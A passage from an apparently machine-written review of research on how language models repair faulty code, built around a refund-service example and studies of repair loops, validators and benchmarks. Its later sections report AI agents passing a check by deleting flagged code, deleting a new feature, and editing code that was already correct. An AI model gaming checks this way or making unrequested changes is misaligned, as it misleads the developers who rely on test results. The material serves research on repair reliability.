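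With only 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, so the model may be no worse at correcting itself than the other two. The three models, all of them old, also classified their own errors. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, so its account of why they were wrong is hard to trust.

Still, part of the idea is plausible, and it fits the results on code. Di and colleagues gave every model the same faulty programs, and the stronger models repaired far more of them. Li gave each model only its own mistakes, which are harder to repair when the model is strong, because it has already avoided the easy ones. A stronger model can therefore be better at repair than a weaker one and still have a lower repair rate, as GPT-6 Astra did on the multi-stage projects described earlier.

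Li's notion of depth does not match the distinction between point errors and structural mismatches. The error in Version C could well come from misreading the daily limit, which would make it deep. Version B contains a correct sanctions check, so its author understood the rule but forgot to connect the check.

### Finding the place and finding the reason

Current models can almost always locate an error in a single expression of a short program. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 such errors, such as a wrong operator or a number off by one, in solutions to LeetCode problems. Agents running on three recent models, Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, had to name the faulty line from the problem description and the code, without running anything or seeing a failed test. They were right 98.2–99.9% of the time, and 96.7–99.9% of the time when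 the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar.

The agents knew that each program contained exactly one fault, and most of the original programs had fewer than 20 lines. Every fault was also in an existing line. A missing call has no faulty line to name, so the result provides a lot of evidence about version A but very little about version B.

Finding the cause is harder in large systems. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 real faults from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. An agent received the incident report and the source code and had to identify the blocks of code responsible. GPT-6 Astra found 86.1% of the right files but only 72.6% of the right blocks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well.

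The wording of the report mattered a great deal. Without a stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named the faulty method, and 65.6% when it named none of the responsible code. One report, on a fault in the coordination service ZooKeeper, emphasised the code that handles voting between machines. Agents often searched only the directory containing that code, although the fault was in the directory above it, and arrived at a coherent but wrong explanation. Version B could lead a model to the same mistake by drawing attention to the sanctions function.

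Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. Of the 124 runs they could analyse, only 26 ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened. But 71 of the other 98 runs succeeded, so this is weaker evidence that agents fail to reconsider than it appears, because an agent that starts in the right files has no reason to leave them.

Knowing the right place may not be enough. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST, which produces a diagnosis without using a language model:

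1. It runs the failing tests and passing tests that use some of the same code.
2. It records which branches the program takes, how values compare, and which functions it calls.
3. In each function, it looks for the condition or event that best separates failing runs from passing ones.
4. It lists up to ten of these differences in the order in which they occur, and adds the list to the description of the problem.

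The researchers tested five agents on 300 GitHub issues. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved 48.5% of the issues without the diagnosis and 70.9% with it. For Qwen3.5 27B, the figures were 31.2% and 56.1%. The researchers then varied the information they gave to one of the agents, running on Qwen3.5.

| Information added to the issue | Issues resolved, of 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Diagnosis of a different issue | 119 |
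| Locations from the diagnosis, without the reasons | 125 |
| Failed tests and their output | 150 |
| Full diagnosis in random order | 150 |
| Full diagnosis | 198 |
| Full diagnosis, failed tests and their output | 234 |

The locations alone produced less than a tenth of the gain, so the model benefited mainly from learning how the failing run differed from the others and in what order. Test output helped too, but far less than the diagnosis.

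FORECAST drew its diagnoses from the developers' own tests. Those tests also decided whether a repair counted, and this agent could not otherwise see them, so some of the gain could reflect access to the tests. Access cannot explain all of it, because another agent, RepairAgent, could run the tests in both conditions and still improved from 44.3% to 89.3% with Haiku 4.5. Neither model is among the strongest now available, and a stronger one might work out more of the diagnosis itself.

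A tool like this would probably help little with version B. A refund to a listed payee and a refund to anyone else run exactly the same lines, and the call is missing from both runs, so comparing them shows only that the payees differ. A structural validator avoids this problem because it checks the program against a rule instead of comparing two runs.

### Being told what is wrong and what is right

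A model may be unable to correct a fault even when the message identifies exactly what it is and where. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports many such cases in code for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from a written configuration. Each of the 186 tasks had three validators, which ran in order. The first checked that the configuration used valid settings, the second that Terraform could turn it into a plan, and the third that it met the task's policy rules.

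Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with access to documentation and up to three rounds of repair, completed 62.9% of the tasks. In 27 of the 69 tasks it failed, the main error was an attribute name the model had invented. The validator flagged the name as unexpected but did not supply the correct one. Unless the model can produce the correct name itself, it can only guess again or remove the line.

An invented name is a point error, and the message identifies it directly, so these failures count against the claim that repair loops reliably correct point errors. They depend heavily on what the model already knows. Invented names accounted for only 2 of GPT-4o's 29 remaining failures. Letting the model search the documentation also helps. Without documentation or repair, 144 of Qwen's 186 configurations failed the first validator, compared with 66 when it could search the documentation.

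GPT-4o had trouble at a different stage. The table shows where its configurations failed before and after repair.

| Result | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the settings check | 27 | 8 |
| Failed the planning check | 19 | 7 |
| Failed the policy check | 9 | 14 |
| Passed all three | 131 | 157 |

Eleven of the 14 remaining policy failures disappeared when Jouini added the policy text to the prompt. Many of these policies required a particular name that the task description had not mentioned, such as "example" for a storage bucket. Jouini attributes the other three to defects in the benchmark. None of the 14 is therefore good evidence that the model could not write a compliant configuration.

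A benchmark would be unfair if it showed a model the rule that will grade it, but a company has good reason to show a coding agent its actual policies. Missing requirements are a common problem in ordinary software too. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) traced failed repairs of software issues to the stage where they went wrong. In most combinations of model and agent, the largest group was runs that missed a requirement the issue left implicit. These made up 24.5–46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination.

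The refund service's specification states both rules, so a model repairing version A or B has the information it needs. If the specification had left out the daily limit, the failed test on version C would show that the second refund of 300 was wrong, but not whether the rule was a limit of 500 a day, a limit of 400 a day, or one refund per customer.

### Faults that hide other faults

GPT-4o's policy failures rose from 9 to 14 after repair, probably because more configurations got far enough to be checked for policy. A configuration that fails the first or second validator never reaches the third, which checks policy. Repair reduced failures at the first two by 31, while 26 more configurations passed everything and five more failed on policy. Jouini uses the term "failure promotion" for cases where fixing an early fault lets a program reach the check that exposes a later one. The totals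 do not rule out that a few repairs also broke a policy rule that the configuration had previously met.

In *LoopVSR*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a system that reads speech from silent video. The system finds the speaker's face, crops the mouth, prepares the images and passes them to a model. In each of three tasks, one fault stopped the system from running and a second lay further along. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, had up to six rounds to repair the system in each task.

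The table gives the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. Extra characters can raise it above 100%. The healthy system's rate is 8.1%. At the start every video failed, so there was no rate to measure.

| First fault | Hidden fault | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the video | Wrong scaling of image values | 100.0% | 8.1% | |
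| Detecting the face | Skipped frames | 67.6% | 8.1% | |
| Loading the video | Mouth crop too small | 105.2% | 71.4% | 8.1% |

In each task, the first repair got the system running again and produced new information. The agent could see that the image values were in the wrong range once the videos loaded, and that the frame sequences were too short once face detection worked. The first error message could not have revealed these second faults, although an agent might have found them by inspecting the code.

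If the loop had stopped as soon as the system ran without an error, it would have accepted all three tasks after the first round, when the transcriptions were still useless. A limit of two rounds would have ended the third task too early. The faults were planted, and the researchers already knew the system's error rate without them, so the loop had a clear target that many projects lack.

The same thing can happen in the refund service. Suppose version B also lacks the function `paid_today`, so every refund crashes before any money moves. A test that only checks that a payee on the sanctions list receives nothing will pass. When the model adds `paid_today` to fix the crash, refunds begin to work and the sanctions test fails for the first time. The repair is correct, but it exposes a sanctions call that was missing from the start.

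## Whether a small edit can reach the correct program

After identifying the cause of a failure, a model still has to choose an edit. Changing one number or operator fixes some faults, but no edit that small can fix others, however many rounds the loop allows.

### Why no limit on single refunds works

Version C of the refund service checks each refund on its own:

```
def refund(customer, payee, amount):
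    refuse_if_sanctioned(payee)
    if amount > 500:
        raise Refused("daily limit")
    pay(payee, amount)
```

If a model replaces 500 with some other limit $t$, the service pays a refund of $a$ exactly when $a \le t$. With the two refunds of 300 on one day, it must pay the first and refuse the second, so the limit would have to satisfy

$$300 \le t \quad \text{and} \quad 300 > t$$

No number does both, so no value of the constant is correct.

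A more complex condition also fails if it uses only the details of the request. Both requests have the same customer, payee and amount, so any rule based only on those three gives both the same answer. Adding the time of day does not help. The right answer at 3 p.m. depends on whether the customer received a refund that morning, so the program has to remember earlier refunds.

Version A already compares the daily total with a limit, which is set to 5,000. The same two requests produce totals of 300 and 600, so changing the limit to any value from 300 up to, but not including, 600 handles this pair correctly. Changing it to 500 handles every pair correctly.

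The proof rules out fixing version C by changing only the comparison. A language model can return a completely new function, and a current model could probably write one that keeps a daily total. It will fail on version C if something confines it to the comparison, such as a tool that permits only small changes, an instruction to change as little as possible, or the tendency to stay close to the failed program that Verma observed in small models.

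### A screening rule that changes in three ways

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated the choice between adjusting a rule and replacing it in a lender's compliance check. Each case has an alert that a name has matched, for example, a sanctions designation or a critical news report, and a chain of one to three companies through which a person holds a stake. The check flags the case if that type of match counts and the stake in the first company is at least 25%.

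The regulator then reinterprets the rule in one of three ways, each at three levels of severity:

- **Threshold:** the required stake rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- **Scope:** some types of match, such as minor news reports, no longer count.
- **Form:** the 25% now applies to the effective stake, which is the product of all the stakes along the chain. The change is more severe when more cases have chains of several companies.

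Each change makes the old check flag too many cases. But after a change of form, no threshold on the first stake is correct, for the same reason as in version C. Suppose one person owns 60% of the only company in a chain, and another owns 60% of a company that owns 30% of the next. Their effective stakes are 60% and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The check should flag the first person and clear the second, but both have a first stake of 60%.

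Two loops proposed repairs. The local loop changed one parameter or clause at a time, either moving the threshold or adding or removing a type of match. If it went three cycles without an accepted change for the same group of errors, the global loop tried replacing the whole check with another from a small library.

Both loops had to satisfy the same acceptance rule, which tested each candidate on past cases relabelled under the new interpretation. Take a candidate meant to reduce false positives, and let $n$ be the number of past cases that the check should clear. Let $b$ be the number of those that the current check gets wrong and the candidate gets right, and $c$ the number where the reverse holds. The estimated improvement and its variance are

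$$\hat g = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad v = \frac{b+c}{n^2} - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}$$

The rule accepts the candidate only if

$$\hat g - 1.96\sqrt{v} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|\{x \in C : h'(x) \ne y(x)\}|}{|C|} \le 0.005$$

Here $C$ is the set of past cases that the current check gets right, $h'(x)$ is the candidate's answer and $y(x)$ is the correct answer. The improvement must be too large to explain by chance, and the candidate must get no more than 0.5% of the cases in $C$ wrong.

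In one run after a change of form, the local loop generated a candidate that no longer counted formal designations. It removed 287 false positives and introduced 4 among 4,561 cases, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points with a lower bound of 5.5. This met the first condition, but the candidate also made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong, so it was rejected under the rule. The global loop later generated a candidate with a check on the effective stake. This one cut false positives by 26.3 percentage points and made only 21 correct answers (0.31%) wrong, so it was accepted.

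The table gives the false-positive rate on later cases, as a percentage averaged over ten runs.

| Change in the rule | No repair | Local edits only | Replacement only | Both loops | Correct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, medium | 28.0 | 1.9 | 28.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Scope, medium | 36.9 | 3.7 | 36.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Form, low | 18.9 | 18.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Form, medium | 27.4 | 27.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
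| Form, high | 34.5 | 34.5 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 2.1 |

Local edits restored the correct rate after threshold changes at every severity, and after nearly all scope changes. After changes of form, the local loop working alone proposed 1,890 edits, and the rule accepted none. Doubling the attempts made no difference at medium severity.

Replacing the component worked in every run at low and medium severity, but in only five of ten at high severity. In the other five, the acceptance rule blocked the correct repair. The simulation flips 2% of answers at random to imitate execution errors. The replacement changed so many answers that these flips alone could make more than 0.5% of the correct ones wrong, which exceeded the rule's tolerance. The rule therefore rejected the exactly correct check 24 times. With the tolerance doubled to 1%, all ten runs recovered and the rule still accepted no harmful change.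 A strict limit on regressions can therefore favour small edits over a larger one that is correct.

### The same loops without the acceptance rule

Akhtyamov also ran both loops with a weaker condition, which accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. Reviewers examined every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. They therefore saw all the false alarms but few of the missed flags, and the easiest way to reduce visible errors was often to stop flagging cases.

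Under this condition, the loops accepted 550 changes, and 309 of them increased the true number of errors. In 49 of 90 runs, the final check missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. After the medium change of scope, it missed 79.7% of these cases on average, although its false-positive rate matched that of the correct check. Threshold changes did little harm because raising the threshold happened to be the right repair.

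With the full acceptance rule, the loops accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals. None of the accepted changes was harmful, and the rate of missed flags stayed at about 2%. The absence of harm is a weak result by itself, because Akhtyamov looked for harm in one half of the past cases after the acceptance rule had tested candidates on the other half, and the same labelling rule applied to both.

The acceptance rule also needs correct labels. When the past cases kept their old labels, the rule rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were the exactly correct check. An outdated test suite can block a correct repair in the same way.

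Neither the agent nor the proposer in this simulation was a language model. The agent was a fixed rule with random errors, and the proposer chose at random from a list of edits. The design also partly determines how work is divided between the loops, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The local list contained no edit that could express the new form, and the library already contained the right replacement. The simulation shows that a loop can detect from failed local edits that it needs a replacement, without being told which kind of change has occurred. It cannot show whether a language model would invent that replacement.

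### Repairs that need several edits at once

Version C has to record each refund and compare the recorded total with the limit. The table shows what happens if a model makes only one of these changes.

| Edit to version C | First refund of 300 | Second refund of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
| Records refunds, still checks only the single amount | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
| Checks a daily total, never records a refund | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
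| Both changes | Pays | Refuses |

If a correct repair has two halves and neither changes a test result on its own, a loop that keeps a revision only if it passes more tests would discard both.

A partial repair can also make the results worse. *Dictionary-Guided Mutation Operators for Automated HDL Repair* (Mastora and Sullivan, 2026) describes a tool that repairs digital circuits written in Verilog, a hardware description language, using step-by-step search rather than a language model. The tool simulates each candidate and scores it, up to 1, on how closely its outputs match the correct ones. It tries many single edits on the suspicious lines, keeps the best one if it raises the score, and repeats this up to four times. If that fails, it switches to a more random search.

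| Circuit | Edits needed | Effect of a partial repair on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with several faults | 6 | Raises it | Repaired |
| Counter with several faults | 3 | Raises it | Repaired |
| Flip-flop with two swapped branches | 2 | Lowers it | Not repaired |
| Multiplexer with wrong case labels | 3 | Lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27 | Not repaired |

The tool succeeded where each correct edit raised the score. The number of edits does not explain the results, since the tool managed six in one circuit and failed on two in another. In the flip-flop (a one-bit memory), one branch should keep the stored bit and the other should invert it. The faulty code swaps them, so correcting only one branch leaves both doing the same thing, and the score falls. An older tool, CirFix, repaired this circuit because its search can keep a worse version for a while, but it failed on the multiplexer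 and the decoder.

A language model can avoid the bad intermediate versions by making all the edits in one revision. These versions become a problem again if the model changes one thing per round and the loop discards every revision that does not improve the results.

### Coding agents and bugs in several places

Recent coding agents can often coordinate several edits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on 404 real bugs whose original fixes changed at least two separate blocks of code. The agents could run the tests and revise their work. The table also shows how often an agent changed every file the developers had changed.

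| Agent | Model | Passed all tests | Changed every file in the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 375 (92.8%) | 267 (66.1%) |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 353 (87.4%) | 304 (75.2%) |
| Gemini-cli | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 174 (43.1%) | 199 (49.3%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-coder-flash | 109 (27.0%) | 163 (40.3%) |

The two strongest agents are good evidence that language models can make repairs in several places, and these models are already about a year old. An earlier paper, *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025), tested individual models on 372 of the same bugs. The best, o4-mini, repaired 26.9%, although its prompt gave the exact location of each bug. With examples of similar fixes and feedback from the compiler and tests, it repaired 35.8%. The improvement since then could come from better models, the agents' tools, or both.

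The high rates are less impressive given the bugs tested. All the edits were in one file for 266 of the 404 bugs, and they were scattered across unrelated parts of the project for only 15. Nashid and colleagues found that success fell as the edits spread further apart and differed more from one another. The bugs also come from public projects, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

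A repair that passes the tests may still be incomplete. Claude Code produced 108 more patches that passed the tests than patches that changed every file the developers had changed, so at least 108 of its passing patches did not change all of those files. Some of these patches may be sound alternatives to the developers' fixes, but others may have left part of the bug unfixed without the tests detecting it.

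### When a correct edit has to spread

An edit can correct one part of a program and leave another part wrong. Suppose the refund service also has a function that pays refunds in bulk, and a model adds a daily total to `refund` only. A customer can then receive 300 through the bulk function and another 300 through `refund`, because the bulk function doesn't add its payments to the total.

Du, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair*, built a system for this problem in hardware projects, where one change often affects many connected modules. It works in four steps:

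1. The agent reproduces the reported failure and records how the circuit's signals change over time.
2. It uses the recording to find a likely cause and writes a first patch.
3. The system lists the parts of the design connected to that patch. The agent inspects them and changes those that need to change too.
4. The agent replays the original failure. If the problem persists, it widens the search for connected parts.

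The system builds its list from the finished design as well as the source code, because searching the source text alone can mislead readers about what an edit affects. One module of the CVA6 processor appears at one place in the source but 60 times in the finished design. A module of the Ibex processor appears at 21 places in the source but only 15 times in the design, because the chosen configuration leaves some out.

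The researchers tested three models on 388 real bugs, with and without the system. The agents never saw the tests used to judge their repairs.

| Model | Resolved by the ordinary agent | Resolved with the system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 273 (70%) | 312 (80%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 243 (63%) | 297 (77%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 258 (66%) | 303 (78%) |

Ordinary agents already resolved most of the bugs, so language models can fix hardware bugs in large projects. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash, removing either the signal analysis or the steps that spread and recheck the patch reduced the number of repairs. Du and colleagues found that spreading and rechecking the patch mattered more.

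In some of the remaining failures, the agent made a small edit where the developers had changed the design. A fault in the Rocket Chip project stalled access to the memory that starts the processor. The agent rerouted that memory in one file, while the developers added a new control bus and moved the peripherals onto it. Nothing in the recorded signals showed that the larger change was the right one.

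Another agent, working on the XiangShan processor, correctly found that a pointer was empty but treated this as a local error, a missing assignment. The problem was structural, because the pointer depended on an index that other parts of the processor had to pass along. The developers rewrote eleven files to pass that index.

### Instructions to change as little as possible

Developers often tell a model to keep its edits small because a small edit has fewer chances to break something. But the instruction also rules out some repairs. If a prompt for version B includes only the file that contains `refuse_if_sanctioned`, and the model may edit only that file, the model cannot add the missing line to `refund`. With version C, a request for the smallest possible change draws the model's attention to the comparison, where no constant would make the program correct.

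Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, limited how much a model could change when repairing a teaching platform written in Python, JavaScript and PHP. The three versions failed 26 security tests between them. For each test, the model could edit only the files and code in its prompt, could not add dependencies, and had to make the smallest change that gave the required security property. If the first patch failed, the model had one more attempt, with the result of the first and, where it had lacked relevant files, more of the code.

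| Result | ChatGPT-5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after one round, of 26 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed after up to two rounds, of 26 | 19 | 21 |
| Unfixed tests where the model edited the wrong place, after one round | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Unfixed tests where the model edited the wrong place, after up to two rounds | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |

Most failed patches were in the wrong place, and many succeeded once the model had another try. This is consistent with the right place sometimes being outside the code the model could edit. But Cheng did not run the same tests without that constraint, so the study cannot show how many repairs it prevented. The second round also supplied both test results and extra code, and either could account for the improvement.

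A limit on edits can help if it still allows every necessary change. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Kraken, a system for optimisation problems such as finding the most profitable production plan. A language model turns the written problem into a mathematical model and then into code for a solver. OPT-Kraken looks for inconsistencies between the problem, the model and the code, and repairs them.

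For a local repair, the system begins with the set $W^{(0)}$ of faulty places. It then adds every place that has to change with them:

$$W^{(k+1)} = W^{(k)} \cup \{v : u \in W^{(k)} \text{ and } (u,v) \in \mathcal{E}\}$$

The pair $(u,v)$ belongs to $\mathcal{E}$ if a change at $u$ requires one at $v$. The process stops when it adds no new places, and the language model may edit only the places in the final set. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the full system corrected 36.9% of wrong programs and broke 0.6% of correct ones. With ordinary rewriting instead of these controlled local repairs, it corrected 24.4% and broke 1.1%.

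### Direct comparisons are rare

Few experiments test language models on both point errors and structural mismatches under the same conditions. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports repair rates by type of exception, which mixes the two. Wynter's test with planted defects comes closer. In that test, the models repaired most of the architecture defects after a validator reported them.

In *Hype Meets Reality*, Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of repair in Stateflow, which represents control software as a diagram of states joined by transitions. They started with FlowRepair, a search tool that makes random edits of fixed types and simulates the results. They replaced 10 of its 15 edit types with suggestions from a language model and tested three models on 19 faults. Each version of the tool had five one-hour runs per fault.

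FlowRepair found valid repairs for 16 of the faults, but for only four when GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-4.1-mini supplied the edits. The table shows some of the faults.

| Repair needed | Language models that succeeded, of three | Original FlowRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a redundant condition | 3 | Succeeded |
| Put a formula in place of a fixed number | 1 | Failed |
| Change `==` to `>=` | 0 | Succeeded |
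| Change `*` to `+` | 0 | Succeeded |
| Change 1 to −1 | 0 | Succeeded |
| Insert a missing expression (two faults) | 0 | Succeeded |
| Start a transition from a different state | 0 | Failed |

The models failed to repair several errors in a single operator or number, so the results do not divide neatly into repaired point errors and unrepaired structural mismatches. Their most reliable success, removing a redundant condition, closely matched an example in the prompt. One fault called for a structural repair, changing where a transition starts, but the language models could edit only text labels, and the original tool found no valid repair for that fault either.

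The experiment also represents a repair loop poorly, because the language model received one label and a list of variables but no information about how its previous suggestions had failed. Irshad and colleagues present the result as a problem with this way of combining language models and search, not as a general limit on language models.

One of the faults in a refrigerator controller combined two others, the redundant condition and the wrong `==`. No language model had repaired the wrong `==` even when it was the only fault, which is enough to explain why they failed on the combination. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble coordinating the two edits, but the original search provides better evidence that the combination was harder. It averaged 13.4 and 7.4 valid patches per run for the separate faults, and 0.4 for the two together.

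*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) compares security fixes that change code in one place with fixes that change it in two. Three older repair models scored 11% to 20% lower on the two-place fixes. However, the score measured how closely a patch resembled the developers' code, so it does not show how many patches worked.

The complexity of the surrounding code may be a poor guide to how hard a repair is. A complicated program can contain a simple wrong constant, and version C is only a few lines long. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) tested models on faulty programs that other tools use to generate hardware. It found no statistically significant link between repair success and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Success was lower on tasks that had more possible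 solutions.

Wu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that language models can make both kinds of repair, if something tells them which kind to attempt. Before editing, OPT-Kraken selects the smallest scope that can contain the whole repair:

- It edits only the code if the mathematical model is right.
- It edits part of the mathematical model, and the code that depends on it, if changes to existing parts are enough.
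- It rebuilds both from the written problem if the evidence shows that local changes cannot be enough, for example because a whole family of variables is missing.

An inequality that points the wrong way, such as $5B \le 2A$ where the problem requires $5B \ge 2A$, needs only a local edit, as version A does. Version C would need the third option, because it has no variable for the daily total. A failed local edit is not enough reason to rebuild, and the system also needs evidence, like the two refunds of 300, that a local repair is impossible.

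When the researchers replaced the choice of scope with one general repair step, the share of wrong programs that DeepSeek V4 Flash corrected fell from 36.9% to 20.6%. The change also removed the evidence and editing limits attached to each option, so losing the choice of scope may not explain the whole drop.

The kind of repair that succeeded depended heavily on where the faulty program came from. When models repaired their own first attempts, local edits produced 69.9% of the successful repairs for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 81.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 48.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For programs from two other generation systems, rebuilding produced most of the successful repairs, 73.0% for OptiMUS-0.3 and 79.2% for SAC-Opt. Because these are shares of successful repairs, they do not show whether local faults were more likely to be fixed than structural ones. The rebuilds ignored the old model and code, so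 they were closer to fresh attempts than to patches.

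## Repairs that break working code or only satisfy the check

A repair loop can end with every check passing and still leave the program worse. The model may break correct code that no check covers, or satisfy a check without correcting the fault, for example by deleting the code it flagged. When a new failure appears after a repair, the repair may have caused it, or may have exposed an existing fault by fixing another. The policy failures in Jouini's Terraform tests were probably exposed in this way.

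### When unguided repair lowers accuracy

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured how often models break correct programs when nothing tells them whether a program is faulty. The study used 20 programming-contest problems and 40 submitted C++ programs for each, some correct and some not. In each round, the model received the current program and a note that it might or might not contain bugs, but no problem description, test results or earlier versions. Hidden tests then showed whether each version was correct.

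Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were each tested in two formats: rewriting the whole file or replacing one block of code per round. Qwen did badly when replacing single blocks. In runs that started from correct programs and always used the model's most likely output, a correct program had a 42.4% chance of being wrong after the next round (the damage rate), while a faulty one had only a 4.1% chance of being right (the repair rate).

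These two rates determine whether another round helps. Let $q$ be the share of programs that are correct now, $r$ the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. After one more round, the share changes by

$$q' - q = (1-q)\,r - q\,d$$

The first term is the gain from repairs and the second is the loss from damage. They cancel out when

$$q = \frac{r}{r+d} = \frac{0.041}{0.041 + 0.424} \approx 0.088$$

Another round of repair should lower the share of correct programs if more than about 9% are already correct. With 50 correct programs out of 100, the model would break about 21 and fix 2, leaving 31 correct. With 5 correct, it would break about 2 and fix 4, leaving 7. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) derive the same condition in *Looping Is Not Reliability*.

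The table gives both rates for each model and format, with the break-even share that follows from them. All figures are percentages.

| Model and format | Correct programs at the start: repair / damage | Break-even | Faulty programs at the start: repair / damage | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one block | 4.1 / 42.4 | 8.8 | 0.4 / 44.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6 / 9.9 | 13.9 | 1.9 / 6.3 | 23.2 |
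| Gemini, one block | 6.2 / 29.3 | 17.5 | 2.3 / 26.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0 / 16.5 | 19.5 | 10.1 / 7.3 | 58.0 |

The 9% break-even share is probably too high for Qwen. It uses the 4.1% repair rate from runs that started with correct programs, where Qwen had introduced every fault itself. When runs started with faulty programs written by others, the repair rate was only 0.4%. Combining that rate with the 42.4% damage rate gives a break-even share of 0.9%.

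Gemini did much better when it rewrote whole files. In runs that started from faulty programs, it repaired code more often than it damaged it. This is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that damage is at least as common as repair.

Some runs kept cycling between versions of a program. In one, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and changed it back in the next round, giving a plausible explanation each time. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct and a faulty program, so the result depended on when the loop stopped.

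Wang-Lin and colleagues also tried to make Qwen edit less often. They measured how its internal activations differed between programs it confidently classified as faulty and programs it confidently classified as correct, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. Qwen stopped editing altogether, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the faulty ones, so the method was no better than switching the loop off.

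The experiment is an extreme case, because a normal repair loop revises a program only after a check fails. If the check is valid, every program in the loop is already wrong, so $q$ is zero and a repair can't turn a correct program into a faulty one, though it can still break parts that worked. Invalid tests and mistaken reviewers send correct programs into the loop, as when three in four of GPT-4o's repairs started from a correct program that had failed one of the model's own tests.

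Vaccarino and colleagues report enough data on Claude Haiku to apply the formula to two sets of logic problems. A model's review guided the repairs in both sets, and one result is above the break-even share while the other is below it. The first two columns and the last one are calculated from the published rates.

| Problem set | Correct before repair | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Break-even share |
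|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 74% | 49% | 7.7% | 86% |
| ProverQA-hard | 78% | 18% | 9.4% | 66% |

Repair raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on FOLIO but lowered it by 3.2 on ProverQA-hard. It broke correct programs at similar rates on both benchmarks, but the model fixed far fewer of the harder problems. Across all models and benchmarks, repair guided by a model's review broke 11.8% of the programs that were correct at first, while DRAGO, which uses fixed checks to decide what needs repair, broke 1.3%.

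### Agents that edit sound code

Coding agents also tend to make unnecessary changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 68.0% of 200 cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 36.5%, according to *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026), a summary of the study.

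Wynter found an even stronger tendency to edit correct code in a smaller test. Three Claude models each reviewed five correct pull requests five times and were told to fix any problems. Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of its 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. But when the models were told to fix a checker's findings and the checker found nothing, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

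The instruction may explain much of that difference, because asking a model to fix any problems implies that there are some. Wynter did not measure how many of the edits broke something. An unnecessary edit may be harmless, but it still adds to what a later test or reviewer has to check.

### Failure reports from an earlier version

An agent may also undo a correct repair because it is working from an old failure report. Suppose it has lowered the limit in refund version A from 5,000 to 500, but its next prompt still contains the report that a refund of 501 went through. If the agent reads the report as describing the current program, it may conclude that the limit is still too high.

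Gao and colleagues first tested what happens when a repair loop continues after success by making Qwen2.5-7B revise each of 30 faulty Python functions three times, even if an earlier revision was correct. When each prompt included test results for the current version, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. In 16.0% of the runs, the model produced a correct program and later broke it. When the model was told only whether the tests had passed, the share of correct programs stayed between 70% and 72%. These losses don't represent the usual result of a repair loop, because an ordinary loop would have stopped once the tests passed.

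To isolate the effect of old reports, the researchers then took a correct program for each of 27 tasks and asked two models to revise it, five times per task for each kind of report. The models could return the program unchanged. The table shows how many correct programs the models broke.

| Report given with the correct program | Qwen2.5-7B, of 135 | Qwen2.5-14B, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for this program | 5 | 4 |
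| Test results for an earlier, faulty program | 12 | 34 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
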